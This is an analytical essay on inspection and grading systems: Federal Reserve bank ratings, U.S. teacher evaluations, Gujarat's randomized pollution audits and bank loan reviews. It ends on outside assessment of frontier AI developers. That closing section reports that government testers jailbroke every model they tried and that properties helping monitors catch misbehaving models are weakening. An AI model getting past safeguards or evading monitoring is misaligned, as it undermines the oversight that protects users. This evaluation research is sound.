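American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that fewer than half of large bank groups were rated well managed from 2021, and only about one-third were in 2023. This exception to the usual high pass rates shows that bank examiners will give many failing grades under some conditions.

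In November 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted 5–1 to let a banking group with one slightly deficient grade still count as well managed. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, voted against.

A change like this can have a large effect without any change in the underlying grades. Suppose that a bank has an 80% chance of an acceptable grade in each category, and that the three grades are independent. If it needs all three, its chance of passing is

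0.8³ = 0.512, or about 51%.

If it may be deficient in one, its chance becomes

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90%.

The actual effect should be smaller, because weaknesses often occur together and the new rule excuses only a slight deficiency. But the example shows how much a pass rate can depend on how regulators combine the grades. The old rule could fail half of all banks even when 80% of the grades in each category were satisfactory.

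In the Federal Reserve's 2026 report, about 80% of large banks were rated well managed, up from around 60% in 2025 and less than 40% in 2024. The Federal Reserve had originally put the 2025 share at less than half, but it revised the figure upward in the 2026 report to reflect the new rule.

If the 60% is the revised figure, as American Banker's account seems to imply, the new definition raised the 2025 share from less than half to about 60%. The further rise to 80% came after the definition changed, so it must have another cause. Banks may have fixed their problems. Examiners may also have become more lenient after the Federal Reserve told them in the fall of 2025 to concentrate on direct threats to a bank's safety and pay less attention to "procedural or documentation shortcomings". Supervisors also closed or downgraded some earlier orders to banks. The published shares can't show how much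 each of these contributed.

Restating old figures under a new definition is normal because it makes the years comparable, but it also makes the effect of the new definition harder to see. The Federal Reserve could avoid this by publishing, side by side for several years, the share of banks that would pass under both the old and new rules.

### Did examiners fail sound banks?

Bowman argued in February 2025 that there was an "odd mismatch" between large banks' finances and their ratings. Capital and liquidity across the banking system had stayed above the required minimums while the ratings got worse. She suspected that examiners were marking banks down on subjective views of their governance. Those markdowns did more damage under the old rule, because a low grade for governance, the least measurable of the three, was enough to fail a bank. *Weighted Noise* gives her some support, since it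 found that too much discretion added noise but no useful information to examiners' grades.

Critics of the change say governance weaknesses come before losses, so examiners who wait for the finances to deteriorate will act too late. For example, examiners gave Silicon Valley Bank a failing grade for weak governance seven months before it collapsed. If its parent company's deficiency was only slight, the parent's own rating would have counted as well managed under the 2025 rule, but the bank's failing CAMELS grade would still have restricted the group.

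That second safeguard may also weaken. In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed to narrow the grounds for a CAMELS composite of 3 or worse and to reduce the weight of the management grade. In the rotation study, state and federal examiners disagreed most about management, which supports the complaint that the grade is subjective. But banks that federal examiners graded more harshly than state examiners did were more likely to get into trouble later, which is weak evidence that disputed grades can contain useful information. If regulators largely ignored the management grade, they could lose some of that information along with the noise.

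Most of the large banks that failed the rating have not collapsed, but their record since 2021 is inconclusive. They may have been sound all along, or the failing grades and limits on expansion may have pushed them to fix their weaknesses.

The restated figure weakens the view that examiners were mostly failing sound banks over minor points, because most of the banks that failed under the old rule would also have failed under the new one. If only about 60% of large banks would have passed in 2025 under the new rule, the other 40% had either a serious deficiency or more than one deficiency. Some of the serious deficiencies may still have been debatable judgments about governance.

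Bowman also concluded from the CRA test's pass rate of about 98% that banks were complying with the law, but when fewer than half of large banks passed the other test, she questioned the test. Her opponents can be just as selective if they treat every high pass rate as inflated and every low one as accurate. Either side may be right about a particular test, but to show that, it needs evidence about the banks other than the pass rate.

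### Telling a correction from a retreat

If examiners had been giving too much weight to the wrong things, correcting this should lower some grades as well as raise others. A bank with well-run committees and a dangerous bond portfolio should now be more likely to get a failing grade. The November 2025 change can't have this effect by itself, because forgiving one deficiency never turns a pass into a fail, but Bowman's instruction to concentrate on financial risks could. If examiners start giving failing grades for capital or liquidity to banks they would previously have passed, that would suggest a real correction. If grades only go up over several years, including years when banks are taking more risk, a retreat is more likely.

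The Federal Reserve could also use its old records to compare the later losses and penalties of banks whose only deficiency was a slight one in governance with those of banks that passed all three parts. If the banks with the governance deficiency did worse even though the Federal Reserve had restricted their expansion, that would be strong evidence for the critics. If they did no worse, Bowman's case would be stronger, though the restrictions might have prevented the losses. The comparison would also be limited because few banks are this large and serious losses are rare. The same comparison using CAMELS grades would cover thousands of banks, and might show whether a poor management grade predicts trouble when the other grades are good.

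Blind re-grading of the same files would help show whether governance grades are too subjective, as Bowman argues. The more often the graders disagreed, the stronger her argument would be.

Researchers could study the CRA proposal by comparing banks just below the new $1 billion limit with banks just above it, before and after the change. The smaller banks would no longer face a community development test. If their community development lending fell relative to that of the slightly larger banks, the test had been increasing it; if not, the test may have been mostly paperwork. But researchers would need good records from both groups, and the proposal would reduce the data that banks with $10 billion or less in assets must collect and report.

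## Teacher evaluations: what adding more grades changed

A scale with few grades, like the four-grade CRA scale, could lead to universal passing in two ways. Firms of very different quality may share the same pass, which hides differences the examiner saw. Examiners may also avoid giving a low grade if the only alternative to a pass is a harsh verdict. In that case, adding a milder low grade should make them more willing to mark people down. American schools tried something close to this in the 2010s, when most states replaced their old teacher evaluations, many of which had only two grades. In schools, the examiner is usually the principal, who works with the teachers every day.

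### Few low grades on any scale

In *The Widget Effect*, Weisberg, Sexton and colleagues (2009) studied 12 school districts in Arkansas, Colorado, Illinois and Ohio for The New Teacher Project, a nonprofit that works on teacher quality. The title refers to the complaint that districts treated teachers as interchangeable parts. Ten districts could supply grades for their tenured teachers, who have strong protection against dismissal. Five of these used a two-grade scale, usually "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", and more than 99% of their tenured teachers passed.

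The other five districts had between three and five grades, and their principals gave the lowest one just as rarely. The report's counts add up to 47 unsatisfactory grades out of about 9,900 in the two-grade districts (0.5%) and 190 out of about 42,400 in the others (0.4%). Most of the grades in the second group came from Chicago, where 69% were Superior, 25% Excellent, 6% Satisfactory and 0.4% Unsatisfactory. Akron had five grades, but in 1,062 evaluations its principals gave the second-lowest only seven times and never gave the lowest. Cincinnati looks like an exception, with 12 unsatisfactory grades out of 185 for classroom teaching, but the sample is small.

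Many of these passes were probably false. In the four districts where the researchers asked, 81% of administrators said that at least one tenured teacher in their school taught poorly. The share of poor teachers could still be small, because one in a school of 40 is only 2.5% of the staff. Teachers' estimates of the share of poor performers in their schools are a more useful comparison, at 5% in Akron and 8% in Chicago.

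Even those figures are rough. Matt Di Carlo of the Shanker Institute, a think tank linked to a teachers' union, pointed out in *Revisiting The Widget Effect* that the survey was voluntary and that in a couple of districts more people answered it than there were full-time teaching posts. A reader from one of the districts commented that some teachers had agreed to resign in return for a milder grade. If that was common, administrators were getting more weak teachers to leave than the grades suggest.

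### The new scales in 24 states

The Obama administration gave states strong incentives to change their evaluations, through a grant competition called Race to the Top and waivers from an unpopular federal education law. States added grades, had principals score lessons against a detailed rubric, and often counted students' progress on standardized tests. Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, collected the results from 24 of the 38 states that had piloted or introduced new systems.

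On average, 0.48% of teachers received the lowest grade, about the same as in the 2009 study. Only Maryland and New Mexico gave it to more than 1%. The share of teachers below "Proficient", the grade for meeting the standard, varied much more, from 0.7% in Hawaii to 28.7% in New Mexico, with a median of about 3%. These seven states show the range:

| State | Grades on the scale | Lowest grade | Next grade, also below Proficient | Above Proficient |
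|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 4 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 35.7% |
| Maryland | 3 | 2.6% | No such grade | 44.6% |
| North Carolina | 5 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Massachusetts | 4 | 0.5% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| Tennessee | 5 | 0.7% | 10.7% | 62.2% |
| Oregon | 4 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 10.8% |
| New Mexico | 5 | 5.4% | 23.3% | 28.6% |

The new scales revealed differences among passing teachers that a two-grade scale would have hidden. In most states, principals divided these teachers between Proficient and a higher grade. But it's hard to believe that 62% of teachers in Tennessee and only 9% in Massachusetts really exceeded the same standard, so the top grades must mean different things in different states.

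Extra grades had much less effect at the bottom of the scale. The three states with five grades put the extra one at the top, so they had no more low grades than the states with four. Maryland had no mild low grade and gave its lowest grade to 2.6% of teachers, close to the median elsewhere for both low grades combined. This is only one state, but it suggests that some teachers who get a milder low grade might have failed if it didn't exist.

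### What evaluators thought and what they wrote

To check whether low grades were rare because few teachers deserved them, Kraft and Gilmour surveyed principals and other evaluators in a large urban district in the Northeast, which had moved from yes-or-no checklists to a four-grade scale in 2012. They asked each evaluator what share of teachers in their school deserved each grade and what share would receive it. They then looked up the grades the schools gave at the end of the year.

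| | Unsatisfactory | Needs Improvement | Total below Proficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2012–13** | | | |
| Evaluators' own judgment | 6.4% | 20.7% | 27.1% |
| Their prediction | 5.6% | 18.0% | 23.6% |
| Grades given | 1.4% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| **2014–15** | | | |
| Evaluators' own judgment | 4.0% | 15.1% | 19.1% |
| Their prediction | 2.4% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Grades given | 1.1% | 5.2% | 6.3% |

If every teacher who got a low grade was one the evaluators judged below Proficient, then in the first year about one in four of the teachers they judged below Proficient got a low grade. About 22% of the teachers who passed would then have been teachers the evaluators themselves judged below Proficient.

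Evaluators already had a milder way to fail someone, Needs Improvement, and they underused it almost as much as Unsatisfactory. This is strong evidence against the idea that they only lacked a milder option. They also used the same four grades for their private judgments and for the official record, so the scale can't explain the gap between the two.

By the third year the gap had narrowed, but only because evaluators had a higher opinion of their teachers; the share of low grades hardly changed. Teaching may have improved, or evaluators may have adjusted their opinions to match the grades they knew they would give. The two surveys also reached mostly different people, though the pattern was the same in the 34 schools that took part in both. The study's main weakness is that evaluators estimated percentages for a whole school instead of grading teachers by name.

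In 2012–13, evaluators gave 12.3% of teachers a Needs Improvement halfway through the year, when the stakes were lower, and 5.1% at the end. Some teachers will have improved in between, but Kraft and Gilmour concluded from their interviews that the higher stakes were the main reason for the drop. The share of Unsatisfactory grades did not fall, so evaluators seem to have been more lenient mainly with borderline teachers.

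Grissom and Loeb (2017), in *Assessing Principals' Assessments*, compared principals' private and official grades for the same teachers. They interviewed 98 principals in Miami-Dade County, asked each to rate up to four teachers in confidence from 1 to 6, and matched these ratings to the official grades the same principals had given. The 14 teachers whom principals privately gave a 1 or 2 for classroom teaching averaged about 3.2 on the official four-point scale, where 3 means Effective. Across the district, fewer than 3% of teachers received less than a 3 on any of the seven standards that principals graded.

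The official grades were still informative. Teachers with a private 6 averaged 3.77 officially, so principals were using the choice between a 3 and a 4 to express some of their private opinion. The official grades also tracked teachers' effects on test scores nearly as well as the private ones did. After adjusting for measurement error, the correlations in math were 0.31 for official grades and 0.42 for private ones, and in reading both were 0.22. As with CAMELS ratings, the order of the grades carried information about performance, even though the pass line did little to separate good from bad.

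Grissom and Loeb note that their six-point scale may have made principals more comfortable giving low scores than the official four-point scale did. The Miami study alone therefore can't rule out the coarser scale as the cause of the gap between the two sets of ratings. But a similar gap appeared in the northeastern district, where the scales did not differ.

### Why principals held back

Kraft and Gilmour also interviewed 24 principals in the northeastern district, and 14 of them mentioned lack of time. A teacher who met the standard needed one unannounced observation, while a teacher below it needed two to four, plus a detailed improvement plan. Several principals doubted that even this would give them enough evidence to justify the low grade. One said that no administrator could "carry through on ten Unsatisfactories simultaneously". Another admitted to giving Proficient marks in areas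 where teachers needed improvement, because he was already busy with two or three who were worse.

Under this kind of triage, the number of low grades would depend on how many a principal can handle rather than how many teachers deserve one. This would also explain why the share of low grades stayed near 6.5% while evaluators' opinions of their teachers changed a lot.

Six principals said the conversations were unpleasant. None said they had raised a grade to avoid one, though some said that others did. Several wanted to give new teachers a chance, or feared that a low grade would make a teacher defensive and less willing to take advice. In Miami, too, teachers in their first two years got better official grades than their principals' private ratings predicted, although a change in Florida's tenure law that year may have contributed.

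Some principals had practical reasons to avoid dismissing anyone. The district could fill a vacancy with a tenured teacher who had lost a post elsewhere, and one principal who had removed a bad math teacher got a worse replacement. Another gave a teacher a passing grade because she had agreed to leave, the kind of bargain the reader of *Revisiting The Widget Effect* described.

Principals elsewhere give similar reasons. For *Why Principals Often Give Overly High Ratings on Teacher Evaluations*, Shaked (2018) interviewed 39 principals in Israel, who said that evaluation took a lot of time and achieved little. Like a bank examiner, a principal who gives a low grade has to deal with the consequences immediately. Adding grades to the scale doesn't reduce those consequences, and in the northeastern district each low grade created extra work. Kraft and Gilmour suggest moving some of the work away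 from principals, for example by having expert teachers do evaluations or setting up a central office to support teachers with low grades.

### Did the reforms produce more low grades?

In response to an early draft of the 24-state study, Rick Hess argued in Education Next's *When Fancy New Teacher-Evaluation Systems Don’t Make a Difference* that the reforms had barely affected the results. Thomas Toch, an education policy researcher, replied there in *Some New Teacher Evaluation Systems Do Make a Difference* that the median share of low grades, then 2.7%, was about three times the old rate.

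Toch added the two low grades together and compared the total with the single low grade in the old systems. That's reasonable if both new grades have consequences, as they did in the northeastern district, because the old "unsatisfactory" had to cover everyone who fell short. But in *Why Reforming Teacher Evaluation Has — and Hasn’t — Succeeded*, Toch's later interview with Kraft, Kraft asked what "needs improvement" means if it brings neither help nor consequences. In that case, it is effectively a passing grade. Kraft thought the share of teachers with the lowest grade had "barely budged", but that up to one in 20 now got a formal signal to improve.

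The reforms probably raised the number of low grades. It's much less clear that the longer scales were responsible, since states changed the observations, the measures and the stakes at the same time. Akron's principals already had five grades before the reforms and hardly used the bottom two.

The low numbers may also be more reasonable than critics assume. The Shanker Institute's *Evaluating The Results Of New Teacher Evaluation Systems* suggests that 2% to 5% is a plausible share of a state's teachers who should be at risk of dismissal each year. In the third year, evaluators in the northeastern district privately judged that 4% of teachers belonged in the lowest grade, which is within that range, but they gave that grade to only 1.1%.

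Washington, D.C., went further than most places. Toch reports that in one year 80% of its teachers were rated effective or better, 17% went on probation and 3% lost their jobs. Administrators and outside observers both graded each teacher, and the district combined their scores with test results. The outside observers may have made a difference. Grissom and Loeb cite a pilot program in Chicago in which principals were much more likely to give the top grade than external observers scoring the same lesson.

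### New Mexico's formula

New Mexico had the most low grades of the 24 states, and its principals had less control over them. A state task force proposed basing half of a teacher's grade on students' test progress. A bill to do this stalled in the state senate in 2012, so Governor Susana Martinez had her education department impose the system by regulation, according to Education Next's *The New Mexico Reform Story*. Unions sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, but the New Mexico Legislature (2020) reports that the court rejected their claim.

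Measures of test progress usually compare teachers with one another, so some teachers must score low however lenient their principals are. Steinberg and Kraft (2017), in *The Sensitivity of Teacher Performance Ratings to the Design of Teacher Evaluation Systems*, simulated how different weights and cutoffs would change teachers' grades. In their simulations, giving these measures more weight meant fewer teachers were rated Proficient, other things being equal. But more weight isn't enough by itself, since the cutoffs that turn scores into grades matter too. Miami-Dade also based half of each grade on test progress in 2012, and in 2015–16 Florida as a whole put only 2.2% of teachers below Effective.

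A formula that produces many low grades isn't necessarily accurate, because a comparison between teachers will always put somebody last, even in a state where everyone teaches well. Klein (2017), in *What's Next for This State's Tough Teacher Evaluation System?*, found teachers divided. One with top scores felt that the state had finally recognized her work, while another with good scores said "they can't explain" the system's objective parts. More than a dozen teachers burned their evaluations outside the Albuquerque district's headquarters two years in a row. The system also counted absences, and the share of teachers missing ten or more days fell from 47% in 2012 to 12% in 2015–16. But one teacher said she had lost points for taking her epileptic son to the hospital.

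In 2017 the state cut the weight of test progress to 35% and allowed more sick days. The share of low grades dipped only slightly, and the Associated Press (2018) reported that almost one in four teachers still received one. The system rested on regulation, not statute, so the next governor could change it without the legislature. In January 2019, days after taking office, Michelle Lujan Grisham ordered the state to stop using its main standardized test in evaluations, according to the Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *Gov. Lujan Grisham issues executive orders on PARCC* (2019). Evaluations still affect careers, because a teacher needs at least three years of successful evaluations to advance to a higher license, according to DeBell's *Elevate NM and Determining Successful Teacher Evaluations* (2024), an education department memo.

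## Pollution audits in Gujarat: changing who picks and pays the auditor

In many inspection systems, firms hire the people who check them, unlike banks, which don't hire their examiners, or teachers, who don't hire their principals. This allows auditor shopping, in which firms choose auditors they expect to be lenient and strict auditors lose clients. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone other than the firm picks and pays the auditor. It had a big advantage over the bank and school studies because a second person can remeasure a factory's pollution and compare the numbers.

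### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995, farmers took Gujarat's government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court then ordered heavily polluting plants to undergo environmental audits, in addition to inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board had too few staff to inspect every polluter, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a nonprofit that helped fund the experiment.

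In most of these audits, the plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and report to the plant and the board.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards the court added against the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, so the threat of decertification was weak, and a plant that had to change auditors after three years could look for another lenient one.

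Judging by their prices, many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants that reported paying for an audit paid 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000.

The board thought the audit reports were unreliable and barely used them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board never acted on them. In 2010 the court refused and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a teaching case from the Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

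### Four changes for half the plants

The board worked with the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists picked 233 of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

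- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but these back-checks were unannounced. They covered the same pollutants at the same spot in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
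- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided the difference by that pollutant's standard deviation, and averaged the results. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little. An honest auditor's errors should run in both directions and mostly cancel out, but an auditor who reports every reading too low will get a clearly negative score.

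Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules to check how accurate the ordinary audits were. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the board. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution in both groups of plants.

### Readings just under the limit

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (dust, soot and droplets in the air), and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checkers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

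Auditors reported a cluster of readings just under the limit, but the back-checks didn't show one. The back-checks should have shown the same cluster if plants were cleaning up exactly as much as the law required, or if a captured regulator had set the limit where most plants could just meet it. Auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checkers found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that making up a reading just under the limit was cheaper than measuring, even at a plant that would easily have passed.

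The table compares the two sets of rules. The figures for all pollutants combine several of the study's estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
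| **Excess of passing readings in audits, all pollutants** | **28.8 points** | **5.4 points** |

About 29% of all readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance. Since 84.5% of readings passed, at least 34% of the passing readings were false (28.8/84.5). The new rules cut that 29% share by 81% and lowered the minimum share of passing readings that were false to about 8%.

Some of the gap under the old rules may have arisen without dishonesty by auditors, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, while the back-checkers arrived unannounced. But plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and there the gap nearly disappeared. The 29% figure may not be exactly right for all control plants, because the sample wasn't fully random. The researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors worked under both sets of rules.

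### The same auditor under both sets of rules

Auditors volunteered for the new system. If the more honest ones had signed up at higher rates, reports would have become more accurate without any auditor changing its behavior, and the reform might have achieved little once the state extended it to all auditors.

Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of the 34 in the second, worked under both sets of rules at once. Across all audits, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit was 15 percentage points lower under the new rules. The difference was 18 points when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, so the same firms were evidently reporting more violations at plants that hadn't chosen them.

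This comparison also makes some other explanations unlikely. If auditors had become more careful because they knew researchers were studying them, or because the higher fees gave them more money for equipment, they should have improved at all their plants.

The comparison isn't conclusive. An audit firm can employ several teams and might have sent its best one to the plants where back-checks were likely. The result is also less certain when the researchers measure each auditor's reading against the back-check, which accounts for real differences in pollution but uses far fewer readings. The within-firm difference then falls short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.12). Still, the estimates are all in the same direction, and a firm that can send a good team when back-checks are likely has the skill to audit accurately.

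### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants in the final survey. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

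The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Pollution fell a lot while compliance hardly changed because the improvement came mostly from plants so far above the limit that they could clean up a great deal and still exceed it. In one group of plants, the average reading for biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic waste in water, was 191 milligrams per liter against a limit of 30.

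The pattern of penalties probably explains why these plants responded most. When the board's own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Before the reform, an extreme polluter could avoid those penalties with a favorable audit, while a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face them even if its audit was honest.

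The new audits worked in Gujarat, where the regulator already punished the worst violations. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants. If the regulator had never acted on bad reports, the audits might have become just as accurate without reducing pollution.

A few very dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the estimated reduction. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that those readings were genuine, since the plants had poor records and their other samples were also bad.

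### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't say, because the treated plants got the changes as a package. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors get higher fees but nobody checks their work, they can take the extra money and keep inventing readings. If the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win work, even with some back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor who is paid less than the cost of measuring has good reason not to measure.

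There is some evidence about the individual parts of the reform. Auditors' pollution readings at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when bonuses for accuracy began, while readings elsewhere stayed flat. The bonuses are the obvious explanation, though something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently had an unexpected back-check at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at such plants.

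The higher fee alone probably wasn't enough. The researchers estimate that an auditor who had taken no measurements before would spend an extra 26,000 rupees to do the audit properly, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old average. An auditor who cared only about the profit from that one audit would still have made more money by making up the numbers.

The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they call these figures "far from definitive".

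It's harder to say how far the results apply to other kinds of audits. A financial auditor needs time to learn a company's books, so the researchers suggest assigning one for longer than a year. Even in Gujarat, auditor shopping wasn't the only influence on the market, since the researchers found some signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. A back-check works best when two people using the same method should get about the same number. It would be less decisive for a bank examiner's grade for management, because two honest examiners could disagree.

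### What was left of the reform

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which took until 2015. J-PAL's press release announcing the change, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said auditors would be "randomly assigned to industrial plants and have their work double-checked for accuracy".

The board kept the first half of that promise. Its software assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither plants nor board staff can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. But by 2019 the board hadn't started on-site back-checks, and its staff only read the audit reports. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only a few "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects the reason was a lack of money or staff, or resistance from existing auditors. The changes 3ie lists don't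 include paying auditors for accuracy.

This is worrying, because the experiment tested random assignment only together with back-checks. A plant can no longer choose its auditor, but it can still offer a bribe to the one it is assigned. An auditor can also save money by inventing readings instead of taking them, and a board official who only reads the report will have trouble spotting this. The reformed system may still be much better than the old one, but the 81% improvement may not have lasted.

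Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar audits but didn't adopt them. In 2019, both states' rules still let firms certify their own compliance. Neither state had Gujarat's court order or its existing pool of auditors.

In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national audit rules that also assign auditors at random. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students published by Law and Other Things, criticizes the rules for not requiring anyone to publish the audit reports. It also objects that a government official's findings override an auditor's when the two conflict, provided the official gives written reasons and a senior official approves.

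That second provision could help or hurt, depending on how officials choose which plants to visit. Their reports could serve as back-checks if they visited a random sample unannounced. But if they visited mainly after a plant complained about its audit, the plant would have a new way to get rid of a bad result. The article's account of the rules doesn't mention back-checks.

### Checking the grades banks give their own loans

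A study of American bank loans suggests that back-checks can also work where there is no instrument to read. The conflict of interest is even more direct than in Gujarat because banks grade their own loans as pass, special mention, substandard, doubtful or loss. A low grade can force a bank to set money aside for losses, which reduces its profits and capital, so the bank has a reason to grade generously.

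Under the Shared National Credit Program, federal examiners check these grades on large loans that several banks share. Banks submit their grades before they know which loans the examiners will review. Regulators choose some loans deliberately, for example because an industry is in trouble, and sample the rest at random, at rates that depend on the loan's size, its last grade and the type of lender. As with the fixed schedule on which state and federal examiners alternated, regulators' suspicions about a particular loan don't decide whether it enters the random sample.

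Gaul, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage*, analyzed about 34,000 yearly loan grades from 2007 to 2015, 30% of which examiners had reviewed. After adjusting for regulators' deliberate choice of some loans, they found that a review made the final grade about 0.04 grades worse than the one the bank had submitted. This is roughly equivalent to lowering one reviewed loan in 23 by a single grade and leaving the others unchanged.

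The researchers also checked whether the sampling was random. If examiners had secretly been picking loans that were going bad, banks should have been marking those loans down before the review. After again allowing for the deliberate choices, the researchers found that banks had not been doing so.

The effect of 0.04 grades is small partly because most loans are sound and deserve a pass. Grades on loans that examiners didn't review fell by about 0.11 a year on average, and by a similar measure, a review increased that decline by 42%. Banks also knew that examiners might review any of these loans, which presumably made them grade more honestly from the start. The study measures the effect of reviewing one more loan in a system with frequent checks, whereas Gujarat's auditors had previously faced almost none.

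Gaul and colleagues also argue that banks overrate loans from the start, because over a longer period the average grade fell by 0.07 a year. This evidence is weaker because a new loan usually starts as a pass and can only stay there or get worse, so some decline is normal even when the first grade was honest. Gaul and colleagues found that loans with higher interest rates declined faster, and concluded that banks had charged for risks that they left out of the grades. But a pass covers loans of very different quality, so a bank could honestly pass a risky loan, charge more for it and expect a greater chance of a downgrade later.

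The study also doesn't prove that the examiners' grades were right. They could be too harsh, as the state supervisors said of their federal counterparts. But the examiners at least moved grades in the direction that loans later tended to go.

The reviews seem to have affected other loans too. Where examiners had reviewed a larger share of a bank's loans, the bank gave lower grades the next year to loans the examiners hadn't reviewed. When the share was ten percentage points larger, those grades were about 0.07 worse. Gaul and colleagues think banks learned from the examiners, since the share of loans that examiners had downgraded made no clear difference. This test doesn't rule out another explanation, that banks may also have become more careful because they expected more scrutiny.

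Inspections had a similar effect in Italy. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019) studied unexpected inspections of banks chosen partly at random, and found that inspected banks became more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning that the borrower had stopped paying properly. In *Bank Supervision and Corporate Credit Supply*, Ivanov and Wang (2024) found that banks in the American program also responded to examiners' downgrades by reducing their lending commitments and giving the loans worse grades in their own risk assessments.

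But a bank can avoid a check by moving its business where examiners don't look. Ivanov, Ranish and Wang (2023), in *Banks' Strategic Responses to Supervisory Coverage*, studied an unexpected change in 1998 that exempted some shared loans from examination. Large lenders used it to keep deals, especially riskier ones, out of the examination program, and borrowing became about 18% cheaper for the companies whose loans were no longer covered. Examiners who then found fewer bad loans in their sample might have thought that lending had become safer, when some of the risk had only moved to loans they didn't examine.

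## How frontier AI developers are assessed by outsiders today

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, can mostly refuse outside inspection, unlike the banks, teachers and factories in the earlier cases. Outsiders do test their models, often before release, but usually because the developer agreed, and the result is seldom a grade the developer could fail.

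Most outside assessments are evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. An AI audit is broader and uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. When developers do grant more access, they typically negotiate a separate contract each time, the public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Several of the paper's contributors have a stake in this because they work for organizations that assess AI models or want to, but the developers' own account, described below, is similar on these points.

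### The British and American government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, so taxpayers fund it and its staff design their own tests. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release since 2023, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute reports findings without giving grades. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarizes the institute's first report on trends in AI, from December 2025. Testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The government called this huge progress. Every model would have failed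 a standard that allowed no bypasses, but the newer ones might have passed if safeguards only had to hold for an hour. The report set no such standard and was "not intended to make policy recommendations".

AISI can be blunt about bad news. Its researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that help a monitoring system catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. However, they describe a trend across models and do not judge whether any particular model was fit for release.

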